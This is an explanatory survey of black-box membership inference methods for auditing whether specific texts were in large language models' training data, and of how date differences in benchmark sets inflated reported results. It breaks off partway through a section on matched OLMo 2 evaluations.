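# Limits of black-box membership inference for auditing large models from outside

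## What membership inference asks and how it scores a text

Membership inference means working out from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the idea began in research on genomic privacy in 2008 and reached neural networks in 2016. For a language model, the record is a piece of text, such as a news story, an exam question or an email. Companies that build large language models now publish little about their training data, so membership inference has become one of the few checks available to outsiders.

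An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a university group or the maker of an exam, usually wants to answer one of three questions. Was a particular benchmark in the training data, so that the model's high score partly reflects having already seen the answers? Does the model hold a particular secret, such as a password or a private address? Did the developer train the model on dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen?

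Membership inference takes one exact text and produces a yes-or-no guess about whether that text was in the training data. This is narrower than any of the questions above, since a benchmark contains thousands of texts and dangerous knowledge can come from documents the auditor has never seen.

A text is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member if it was not. A membership test gives a text a score and classifies it as a member if the score passes a threshold. Privacy researchers designed these tests as something an adversary would do to expose whose records a model was trained on, so they are called membership inference attacks in the literature.

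### Token probabilities, loss and the threshold

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An auditor who can see these probabilities can feed in a text and find the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next.

Training pushes these probabilities up on the training texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training lowers as the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities. Dividing it by the number of tokens, n, gives an average that allows comparison between texts of different lengths. This average is the loss of a text x:

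loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and ranks texts in the same order.

The simplest membership test uses the raw loss. Members should have lower losses because training reduced them, so the auditor picks a threshold and classifies every text with a loss below it as a member.

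For most texts, however, training on them lowers the model's loss only slightly. Carlini and colleagues report that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, went over its training data about twelve times, yet its loss on training texts was only about 10% below its loss on unseen ones. Developers of later models have typically used much larger collections and gone over them about once. Membership inference may still work on some individual texts, because training lowers the loss on them far more than on the average text.

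### What counts as a good test

Researchers evaluate a membership test on texts whose status they know, or believe they know. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. A more lenient threshold raises both rates.

The usual summary is the AUC, which covers every threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The alternative is to report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, random guessing catches 1% of members, so a higher true positive rate indicates that the test has some signal.

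The two measures can disagree badly. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical tests. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes a few people with certainty, while the second is practically useless. An AUC averages in the same way, so a handful of certain hits among thousands of random guesses barely lifts it above 0.5.

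The opposite failure also occurs, when a test has a respectable average accuracy but cannot confidently identify any members. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs and held back another 25,000 as non-members. The loss test was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the test was surest were members, only 48% were. Among the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members. The test was good at detecting non-members, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

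An auditor who means to accuse a developer needs texts that the method flags with high confidence, so the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is more relevant than AUC. Papers on language models mostly lead with AUC and add the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. At 5%, the method wrongly flags one in twenty texts that were not in the training data. Test sets are often too small to measure performance at stricter rates. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) assembled the WikiMIA set from Wikipedia in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It has 394 non-members, so a false positive rate of 1% rests on about four texts.

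### Looking at the least likely tokens

Shi and colleagues start from the idea that a text the model has not met will probably contain a few words it finds very improbable, while a text from the training data will contain fewer. Their score, Min-K%, ignores the easy tokens. It sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the lowest K percent and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least probable tokens

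A higher value, closer to zero, points to membership. Some later papers flip the sign so that a lower value points to membership, as with the loss, so it is worth checking the sign before comparing tables. Shi and colleagues set K at 20 after a small trial on held-out texts and kept that value.

For example, suppose each word in "The ferry to Stornoway leaves at seven on winter mornings" is one token, and a model gives the ten tokens the following invented probabilities.

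| Token | Invented probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| ferry | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| to | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Stornoway | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| leaves | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| at | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| seven | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| on | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| winter | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| mornings | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The logarithms add up to about −20.7, so the loss is 2.07. Twenty percent of ten tokens is two, and the two least probable are "ferry" and "Stornoway". The Min-20% score is the average of −4.61 and −3.91, which is −4.26.

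Now suppose that training on this sentence had raised the probability of "ferry" to 0.10 and of "Stornoway" to 0.20 and changed nothing else. The loss falls by 0.46, to 1.61. The two lowest log probabilities are now −3.00 and −2.30, so Min-20% rises by 1.61, to −2.65. Min-K% changes more because it averages only the least probable tokens, where the change is likely to be.

Neither number alone is good evidence of membership. A sentence that was not in the training data might use such ordinary words that the model gives every token a probability of 0.30. Its loss would be 1.20 and its Min-20% score −1.20, so both measures would make it look more like a member than the ferry sentence does after training. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this weakness in Min-K%, which tends to label unseen text as training text when the words are common.

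### Correcting for easy text

Most of the other scores try to estimate how probable a text would be if the model had not trained on it, and then subtract or divide that out. Carlini and colleagues showed why this correction is needed when they generated 200,000 passages from GPT-2 and sorted them by perplexity, hoping that the most probable would be memorized training text. Many of the top passages were repeated phrases like "I love you", or the numbers from 1 to 100.

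Their cheapest remedy was zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. A repetitive passage compresses to almost nothing, so dividing by the compressed size penalizes it:

zlib score(x) = loss(x) / (size of x after compression)

A low zlib ratio suggests membership, because the model assigned the text a high probability and the text did not compress easily. For one batch of 200,000 passages, the team inspected 100 high-ranked candidates under each score. Nine of those picked by perplexity were memorized, compared with 59 of those picked by the zlib ratio. However, a compressor detects little besides repetition, and the zlib ratio mostly turned up text that was common on the web, such as headlines and licences. Compressed size also grows with text length while average loss does not, so the ratio can only be compared between texts of similar length.

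A second language model is a better judge of how ordinary a text is. The reference score is a difference between two losses:

reference score(x) = loss of x under the audited model − loss of x under the reference model

If both models find the text easy, the difference is near zero. If only the audited model does, the difference is clearly negative, and a likely explanation is that this model trained on the text. Carlini and colleagues used smaller versions of GPT-2 as references, reasoning that a small model has less room to memorize. (They took ratios of log-perplexity; the subtraction is the form that Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) use in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*)

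The ideal reference model would have trained on the same kind of data as the target model, but on different documents. Duan and colleagues tried a range of candidates and found that most worked poorly and that choosing among them was largely trial and error. Developers who collect as much web text as they can will collect many of the same documents, so a reference model may also have trained on the suspect document. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, trains many reference models of its own, which is often impractical at the scale of large language models.

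Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, dispense with the reference model and alter the text instead. "The ferry to Stornoway leaves at eight on winter mornings" should be about as probable as the original to anyone who has not read the original. If the version with "seven" is much more probable, the model may have met that exact sentence. The score is again a difference:

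neighbour score(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the altered copies

The altered copies must be as natural as the original, because their loss is used to estimate what the original's loss would be if the model had not trained on it. Clumsy substitutions raise the copies' loss and make a text the model never trained on look like a member. Mattern and colleagues produced the copies with BERT, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. If the last word of "The movie was great" is blanked out, BERT may suggest "bad", which changes the meaning. So they left the original word in place but randomly erased most of the numbers BERT uses to represent it, which let BERT suggest other words while keeping some of the original meaning. They then took the 100 most suitable copies, each with one word changed.

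ReCaLL, from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, changes what comes before the text. The auditor measures the log-likelihood of the text, which is the loss with its sign reversed, first alone and then after a prefix P made of several passages that are known non-members:

ReCaLL(x) = log-likelihood of x after P / log-likelihood of x alone

Both log-likelihoods are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less probable. A member whose log-likelihood drops from −2.0 to −2.6 scores 1.3, and a non-member whose log-likelihood drops from −2.0 to −2.2 scores 1.1. Xie and colleagues found that the log-likelihood drops further for members. They suggest this may be because an unfamiliar prefix acts like a little extra training on other material, which lowers the probability of memorized text more than that of text the model hasn't memorized.

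ReCaLL needs known non-members, which an auditor can usually get by taking texts newer than the model. Xie and colleagues originally tested it under easier conditions. They drew their prefix passages from the non-members in the test set itself, tried prefixes of one to twelve passages, and reported the best result. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) calls the reliance on known non-members an unfair advantage over methods that don't use them, and notes that ReCaLL's accuracy varies considerably with the random choice of passages.

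The newest scores also use the probabilities the model gave to tokens other than the one that came next. Min-K%++, a 2024 refinement of Min-K%, takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability at that position and divides by the standard deviation, so that a token's surprise is judged relative to how uncertain the model was there. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) measures the distance to the model's most probable token instead of the distance to the average. This separates two cases that Min-K%++ can score alike, one where the model spread its probability over many tokens and one where it was confident of a different token. The second is better evidence against membership, because training penalises confident mistakes.

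*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Energy Transfer Detection. It subtracts from each token's loss a multiple of the entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was at that point. A low loss therefore counts as strong evidence of training if the model was otherwise uncertain, but only weak evidence if the next word was obvious. The method counts only the first appearance of each token, because a repeated word is easy to predict from the text itself. Both steps address a problem that remains nearly six years after the GPT-2 experiment, which is that a model can predict some text without having trained on it.

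### Tests that use only generated text

All of these scores require probabilities, but some services return only the text of a reply. The auditor then has to infer membership from that text.

DE-COP (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a multiple-choice quiz. The auditor takes a passage from the suspect book, has another language model write three paraphrases of it, and asks the audited model which of the four is the original. One version of the question, from *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), is "Which of the following passages is verbatim from your training data?" Models tend to favour certain answer letters whatever the content, so the auditor repeats the question with the options in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages from one book give 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct.

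Paraphrases often read like paraphrases, so a model might spot the original by its style and beat the 25% expected from guessing without having seen the book. Duarte and colleagues therefore ran the same quiz on books published in 2023 or later, too late for the models to have trained on them, and used the average score on those books as the baseline. They count a suspect book as training data if the model scores markedly higher on it. On older, suspect books, ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 picked the original 72% and 73% of the time, respectively.

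Duarte and colleagues also gave 50 passages to ten people, who chose correctly 34% of the time, a little above chance. They did better on the recent books than on the old ones, the reverse of the models' pattern. This makes it less likely that the paraphrases of older books were easier to spot, but does not rule it out, because a language model may pick up differences of style that people miss. The suspect books also differ from the baseline books in age as well as in suspected membership. Results varied with which model wrote the paraphrases. Claude 2.1's AUC was 0.948 when an earlier Claude had written them and 0.884 when ChatGPT had. The suspect books were mostly bestsellers, which reviewers and fans quote widely online, so a model could recognize a passage even if its developer had not used the book.

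The quiz also depends on the model's ability to answer questions. Hallinan and colleagues found that DE-COP performed close to chance on the older open models they tried, and they suspect those models were too weak at answering questions for their answers to be very informative.

A more direct approach is to give the model the start of a text and see whether it continues with the real ending. Exact continuation is rare, though. When Duarte and colleagues tried it on their suspect books with a 32-token opening, ChatGPT came close to the true text in 1.4% of cases. Hallinan and colleagues lower the bar by sampling many continuations and measuring partial overlap. Their procedure has three steps:

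1. Give the model the first half of the text, with an instruction to continue it, and collect 50 or 100 different continuations.
2. For each continuation, compute its coverage of the real second half: the share of words there that belong to a run of at least L consecutive words also found in the continuation.
3. Combine the results into one score, for instance by keeping the highest, and call the text a member if the score passes the threshold.

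Suppose the real ending is "leaves at seven on winter mornings" and L is three. The continuation "leaves at seven every day" shares the run "leaves at seven", so it covers three of the real ending's six words and scores 0.5. "Departs at eight in winter" shares no run of three words and scores 0.

Hallinan and colleagues favour the highest score over the average because one close reproduction in a hundred attempts may be the only visible sign of memorization. This assumes that a model will rarely reproduce a text it did not train on, which is reasonable for a novel but much less so for a standard contract clause or a form letter. For such texts, an auditor would need to know how often the model reproduces comparable documents from outside the training data.

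The quiz uses roughly 100 times as many tokens as the passage contains and needs a second model to write paraphrases. With 50 continuations, the overlap test uses about half as many tokens as the quiz, and more continuations generally improve its result.

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents SimMIA, which samples one word at a time instead of a whole continuation. In a whole continuation, once the model writes a word that differs from the original, it bases every later word on its own version, which makes the rest harder to compare with the original. SimMIA avoids this by sampling each word from the true text that precedes it. The auditor supplies the first word and samples many candidates for the second, then supplies the first two words and samples candidates for the third, and so on to the end.

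An exact match earns full credit, and a near-synonym earns partial credit. Yi and Li convert words into lists of numbers in such a way that words of similar meaning get similar lists, and they rescale the similarity between the sampled word and the real one to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the samples, this gives a score s for each position. The last step borrows from ReCaLL. The auditor repeats the whole exercise with known non-members placed in front, and compares:

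SimMIA(x) = −(1/L) × Σ [ s(word i, after the non-member prefix) / s(word i, without it) ]

L is now the number of words in the text. Members lose more when the prefix is there, so their ratios are smaller and, with the minus sign, their scores are higher. (ReCaLL's ratio goes the other way because log-likelihoods are negative.)

Both ideas seem to help. On 32-word Wikipedia passages with the open model Pythia-6.9B, SimMIA's AUC was 0.70. It fell to 0.56 when Yi and Li went back to sampling whole continuations, and to 0.57 when they dropped the prefix. The members in that test set are older than the non-members, so some of the difference may come from dates. SimMIA also needs a lot of sampling. At 100 samples per position, with and without the prefix, a 32-word text takes about 6,200 sampled words. Yi and Li cut the number of samples to ten when they had to pay for commercial models.

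### What the interfaces return

An auditor with black-box access can only query the model. With text-only access, queries return only generated text; with probability access, they also return the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Papers use the term "black box" inconsistently. Shi and colleagues use it for a setting in which the auditor can compute the probability of any token in any text. Yi and Li use it for a setting with no probabilities at all, and Mattern and colleagues call probability access "grey-box". A claim that a method works on black-box models therefore may or may not assume access to probabilities.

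| Test | What the interface must return | Work for one passage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | Probability of each token in a text the auditor supplies | One pass over the text |
| Reference model | The same, from both models | One pass in each model |
| Neighbour comparison | The same, for the altered copies too | 101 passes with 100 copies |
| ReCaLL | The same, with and without a prefix | Two passes |
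| Min-K%++, Gap-K%, Energy Transfer Detection | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each position | One pass |
| DE-COP | Generated text | Three paraphrases, 24 answers |
| Overlap of continuations | Generated text | 50 to 100 continuations |
| SimMIA | Generated text | 10 to 100 samples per word, twice |

Every row of the table is available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Commercial services provide less access, and that access has shrunk. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 let outsiders compute the standard scores on texts they chose, and Shi and colleagues used it to run Min-K% on excerpts from copyrighted books. But it did not give the full distribution over the vocabulary, which Min-K%++ needs. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3 version they tested. With ChatGPT, Duarte and colleagues could get only some of the probabilities for tokens in the model's own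 replies.

In January 2026, Yi and Li reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini returned log-probabilities for the tokens it generated, while GPT-5-Chat, from the same company, showed how it had split the text into tokens but gave no probabilities. For GPT-5-Chat, Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Haiku and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, they list no results for loss, zlib, Min-K% or ReCaLL, which they describe as inapplicable to such models. Access can differ between two models from one company, so an auditor has to check the exact version.

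Probabilities for generated tokens are a poor substitute for probabilities on supplied text. The auditor can send the opening of a document and see the next word the model generates, along with its probability. Unless that word matches the document's real next word, the auditor learns little about the real word's probability except that it was not certain. Min-K% depends on improbable words, which seldom appear in a sample.

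Partial information still helps a method designed to use it. Yi and Li tested SimMIA with increasing amounts of the information available from GPT-4.1-mini, again using Wikipedia passages separated by date. The AUC was 0.85 with text alone, 0.87 with token boundaries added, and 0.94 with the probabilities of the generated tokens added as well.

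## How differences between the test texts produced false success

The Wikipedia passages used to score SimMIA came from two different periods, and so did the texts used for many of the best results published since 2023. A test that favours older text will do well on such passages even if it cannot detect training. Researchers call a difference between members and non-members that has nothing to do with training a distribution shift.

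### WikiMIA and the tests that followed

To evaluate a test, researchers need texts that they know were or were not in the model's training data, and these are hard to find when the developer keeps that data secret. Shi and colleagues got round this problem in WikiMIA by using dates. Their non-members are Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which could not be in the training data of an earlier model. Their members are an equal number of event pages from before 2017, which are probably in most models' training data because most developers train on Wikipedia.

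The labels are probably right, but at least six years separate the two groups. Pages about events nearly always contain dates. The training data for a model trained in 2022 contains "2014" far more often than "2023", and it also mentions the people and organizations that were in the news in 2014. The model would therefore tend to assign a higher probability to a 2014 page than to a 2023 page, even if it was trained on neither.

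On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five open models. Shi and colleagues also built BookMIA, which compares excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized with excerpts from 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.88 on it with GPT-3. They then used the threshold that best separated the two groups to test 100 books from Books3, a collection that includes many copyrighted works. In nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data. But Books3 dates from 2020 or earlier, so a threshold that separates old books from new ones might have flagged many of these excerpts even if GPT-3 had not been trained on them.

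Other researchers adopted the approach quickly. In *SoK*, a 2024 review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues trace it to two 2023 papers that reported AUCs of around 0.8. They count at least ten later methods tested on the same or similar sets. By 2024, Min-K%++ had reached 0.84 on WikiMIA. Duan and colleagues were the first to suggest that the dates explained much of this success. They found that AUCs rose as the time between members and non-members grew.

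### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this suspicion with three simple procedures that guess membership from the text alone. If such a blind baseline does better than chance, the members and non-members differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model.

- **Date detection** extracts every date in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date falls before a cutoff. A recent page that mentions only old dates will fool it.
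- **Bag of words** is a classifier that sees which words a text contains but not their order. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the members and non-members and tested it on the other 20%, because some combination of words will always separate texts the classifier has already seen.
- **Greedy selection** looks for rare giveaways. It finds the short phrase that is most common among members relative to non-members, adds it to a list and repeats the search. It then labels a new text a member if the text contains any phrase on the list. Because it looks for a few confident hits, it suits low false positive rates.

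On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, date detection identified 52.3% of members and the bag of words identified 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++. For each of eight test sets, the table compares the best blind result with the best published result from a membership test.

| Test set | Members / non-members | Measure | Best published test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Event pages before 2017 / from 2023 | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
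| BookMIA | Memorized older books / books from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020 / August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | All earlier papers / March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | February 2023 / March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
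| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before / after February 2019 | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these wins are narrow, and the comparison is not quite even, since the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of each set and most membership tests do not. On BookMIA, the blind AUC fell to 0.80, below the 0.88 for Min-K%, when Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and the test portions. A blind baseline can still undermine a result when it scores lower. Because a classifier that never queried GPT-3 reached 0.80, it is unclear how much of the 0.88 came from GPT-3's training. Min-K% may well have detected some real members, but we cannot tell from this set how many.

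Meeus and colleagues ran their own bag-of-words classifier on six sets and listed the words it relied on. On WikiMIA its AUC was 0.99, and the most useful words were years. On BookMIA it was 0.94, partly because contractions such as "didn't" were more common in one group than in the other. The lowest AUC, 0.60, came from a set of paper abstracts. Abstracts rarely contain dates, but words such as "training" and "github" had become more common over time.

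The classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on the Pile, a public training collection whose makers held back a random portion for testing. An AUC near 0.5 is expected when members are chosen at random. Most membership tests also do little better than chance on that data. However, a blind AUC near 0.5 does not guarantee that two groups match, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

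### Why repairs tend to fail

Researchers have tried to keep the convenience of dated texts while removing the differences between them. Meeus and several of the same colleagues built the Project Gutenberg set in 2023, using only books first published between 1850 and 1910 to limit the differences between members and non-members. But Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, had added the members before February 2019 and the non-members after it, and in the meantime had changed the standard text at the top of its files. One link ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones. Using the first 1,000 characters of each book, greedy selection identified 55.1% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

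Removing the formatting reduced the false success but did not eliminate it. Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of members from the books' text alone. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, and their classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. One reason was that the books added later contained fewer racial slurs.

Another repair is to narrow the time gap between members and non-members. The month-against-month arXiv set compares papers from February 2023 (members) with papers from March 2023 (non-members). Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on March 14, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term associated with a large computer vision conference whose deadline was March 8. Words that identified members, such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent", were weaker signals, and the blind baseline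 caught only 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best membership test did about the same, catching 2.5%. The repair nearly worked, but the resulting set covers only one month of the training data.

LAION-MI, a dataset for testing membership inference on image generators, was built with more care. Its members were English captions, and its non-members were captions translated into English from other languages. The texts were then selected so that a classifier could not easily tell the two groups apart on average. But a few of the original English captions contained characters that the translation program never produced, such as the non-breaking space, or rarely produced, such as stray Cyrillic letters. These captions were too rare to affect the average, but they let the blind baseline identify 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. An auditor who needs a low false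 positive rate relies on unusual texts like these.

Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can bias even a random split. Many non-members in the Pile share long runs of words with the training data, so Duan and colleagues removed those that overlapped most. Their strictest version excluded any non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that this filter raised the blind AUC from 0.50 to 0.73 on arXiv papers and from 0.51 to 0.86 on GitHub code. Because so much code repeats other code, the non-members that remained were mostly unusual.

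### Shift can also lower a score

In *OLMo-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give auditors good reason not to discount published results by a fixed amount. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data, so anyone can check membership. They first built a matched set of texts, choosing members that resembled the non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind classifier scored about 0.50 on it. For a second, shifted version, they kept the same non-members but drew the members at random from the training data, matching only the number of texts and their total length. In one collection of academic papers, this made the average member nearly nine years older.

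Because the models and the non-members stayed the same, any change in AUC must come from the choice of members. The table shows how AUC changed from the matched version to the shifted one for six of the 14 tests compared.

| Test | Web pages on mathematics | Academic papers | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | +0.29 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
| Min-K% | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| Min-K%++ | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
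| zlib | −0.31 | −0.20 | +0.25 |
| ReCaLL | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.13 |
| Expectation maximization | +0.42 | −0.17 | +0.06 |

The same shift can raise one test's AUC and lower another's. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the loss rose by 0.29 while that of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31. One possible reason is that short or repetitive members compress well, which raises their zlib ratio even when their loss is low. The direction can also vary for a single test, since the AUC of the zlib ratio rose by 0.25 on code. All 14 tests changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text. An auditor who measures an AUC of 0.75 on unmatched texts therefore cannot know whether the true figure is higher or lower.

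### The O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

Outside audits of commercial models face the same problem. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) investigated whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Tim O'Reilly is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

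The audit used DE-COP, the quiz in which a model must pick an original passage from a set that also includes three paraphrases, on 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books. O'Reilly Media lets anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, so the team could score free and paywalled text separately. For GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, they compared 19 books published before 2023 with five published in 2024.

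GPT-4o's AUC across books, based on its average quiz result for each book, was 0.82 on paywalled text, meaning it did better on the older book in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of an older and a newer book. With so few books, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The AUC for single paragraphs was only 0.64. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.56 and 0.54 across books.

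The team did not know whether any of the 19 older books was in the training data. The AUC therefore measures how differently GPT-4o performs on older and newer books, and training is only one possible explanation for the difference. Dates affect DE-COP less than they affect WikiMIA, because the paraphrases keep the names, dates and subject of the original. But GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its cutoff. It can evidently spot many originals by style, and this may be easier in some books than in others. If originals happened to be harder to spot in a few of the five newer books, the result could look like evidence of training.

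In one of several checks, Rosenblat and colleagues gave the quiz on the same books to GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o. Mini showed almost no gap between old and new books, which counts against any effect of age that all models would pick up. However, Mini was much worse than GPT-4o at spotting originals in the newer books, at 57%, so it may have missed differences of style that GPT-4o detected. It may also have memorized less because it is a smaller model.

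The next test moved the cutoff date. If the style of the books had drifted steadily, an earlier false cutoff should produce a similar gap. False cutoffs gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for single paragraphs, compared with 0.635 at the true cutoff. This only weakly supports the training explanation, because the confidence interval for the true cutoff runs from 0.504 to 0.750.

Some false cutoffs after October 2023 gave even higher values. The team investigated and found that O'Reilly Media had released draft chapters of two of the five "unseen" books before the cutoff. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the real gap is probably larger than the reported one. Excluding one of the two books, *Building Green Software*, raises the AUC on all text from 0.79 to 0.86. But only three newer books have no known early release, which is a very small baseline.

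The team also shuffled the "before" and "after" labels 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of the shuffles produced an AUC of 0.82 or more, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the labels are based only on publication dates, so the shuffling cannot separate the effect of training from that of age. A blind baseline would be a more direct check. It would test whether a classifier that never queries GPT-4o is also better at picking out the originals when the books are older. Rosenblat and colleagues do not report one.

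The evidence about the paywall itself is weaker. GPT-4o's lower AUC on free text, 0.64, may not mean that it was trained on more of the paywalled text, because free text consists largely of chapter openings, which read differently from the rest. When the team compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled passage after it, the AUC was 0.80 for the free text and 0.74 for the paywalled text, and the difference was not significant. All the books were also in LibGen, a pirate library, and other sites may have quoted parts of them. The audit gives some reason to suspect that GPT-4o was trained on text from many of the older books, but it provides little evidence of how OpenAI might have obtained that text.

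### WikiMIA-25

Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25 to test SimMIA on current commercial models. Earlier test sets go out of date because companies withdraw old models, and the replacements may have trained on pages that those sets treat as unseen. The members in WikiMIA-25 come from events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members from events added between March and September 2025. On 120 passages of each kind, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.87 with Claude-4.5-Haiku and 0.75 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its AUC with GPT-5-Chat was 0.76, or 0.90 when Yi and Li gave credit only for exact matches.

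The members and non-members in WikiMIA-25 are more than eight years apart, and Yi and Li report no blind baseline. Their results for Pythia-6.9B, whose training data dates from 2020 and earlier, suggest that the dates matter. On 32-word passages, the AUC of the loss rose from 0.64 on WikiMIA to 0.73 on WikiMIA-25, ReCaLL's from 0.86 to 0.96, and SimMIA's from 0.70 to 0.85. Both sets take their members from before 2017, and the most obvious difference is that the non-members in WikiMIA-25 are about two years newer.

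ReCaLL and SimMIA may be especially sensitive to dates, because both place known non-members in front of the text being tested. In WikiMIA-25, those non-members come from 2025. After passages about events in 2025, a model will probably assign higher probability to similar content, which would make the 2025 texts easier to predict and the 2015 texts harder. Under both methods, that pattern would count as a sign of membership.

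Yi and Li's test of SimMIA on the Pile did not settle the matter, because they used the strictest version, from which Duan and colleagues had removed the overlapping non-members. With Pythia-6.9B, SimMIA's AUC on this version was 0.74 for arXiv papers and 0.84 for GitHub code, while the bag-of-words classifier that Meeus and colleagues ran on it scored 0.73 and 0.86. SimMIA beat the classifier on some other kinds of text, including mathematics problems, where it scored 0.91 against 0.80, so part of its signal may be real. Judging its results on GPT-5-Chat, Claude and Gemini would still require a blind baseline on WikiMIA-25 itself.

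## How much signal remains when the texts are matched

A randomly held-back portion of the Pile provides matched texts for any model trained on the rest, such as the open Pythia models. Duan and colleagues used it in 2024 to evaluate five membership tests: the loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, neighbour comparison and the reference score.

### Near chance on the Pile

The models tested ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The texts were excerpts of up to 200 words from seven sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, plus a sample from the Pile as a whole. With the largest model, AUCs on the whole-Pile sample ranged from 0.511 for neighbour comparison to 0.558 for the reference score. Outside GitHub code, the highest AUC for any combination of test, source and model was 0.582, for the reference score on general web pages.

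The AUC reached 0.717 on GitHub code. Some of this may come from removing non-members that overlapped with the training data, a step that affects code most. On average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back code also appeared in the training set, compared with 33% for Wikipedia.

These results left open whether the tests would do better on newer models. Pythia had only one stage of training, on a broad mixture of text, whereas developers now add later stages with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets.

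### The matched test on OLMo 2

Shi and colleagues drew the matched texts for OLMo-DETECT, published in October 2026, from nine collections across OLMo 2's three training stages. Pretraining used web pages, academic papers, code and similar text in bulk. Mid-training added better material, such as mathematics problems and answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Post-training taught the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

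They chose the non-members first, either from portions the developers had held back or from parts of the original sources the developers had not used. Then they searched each model's full training data for every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate, and discarded any text with 20% or more of its runs in that data. In the remaining non-members, an average of 5.3% of the runs also appeared in the training data.

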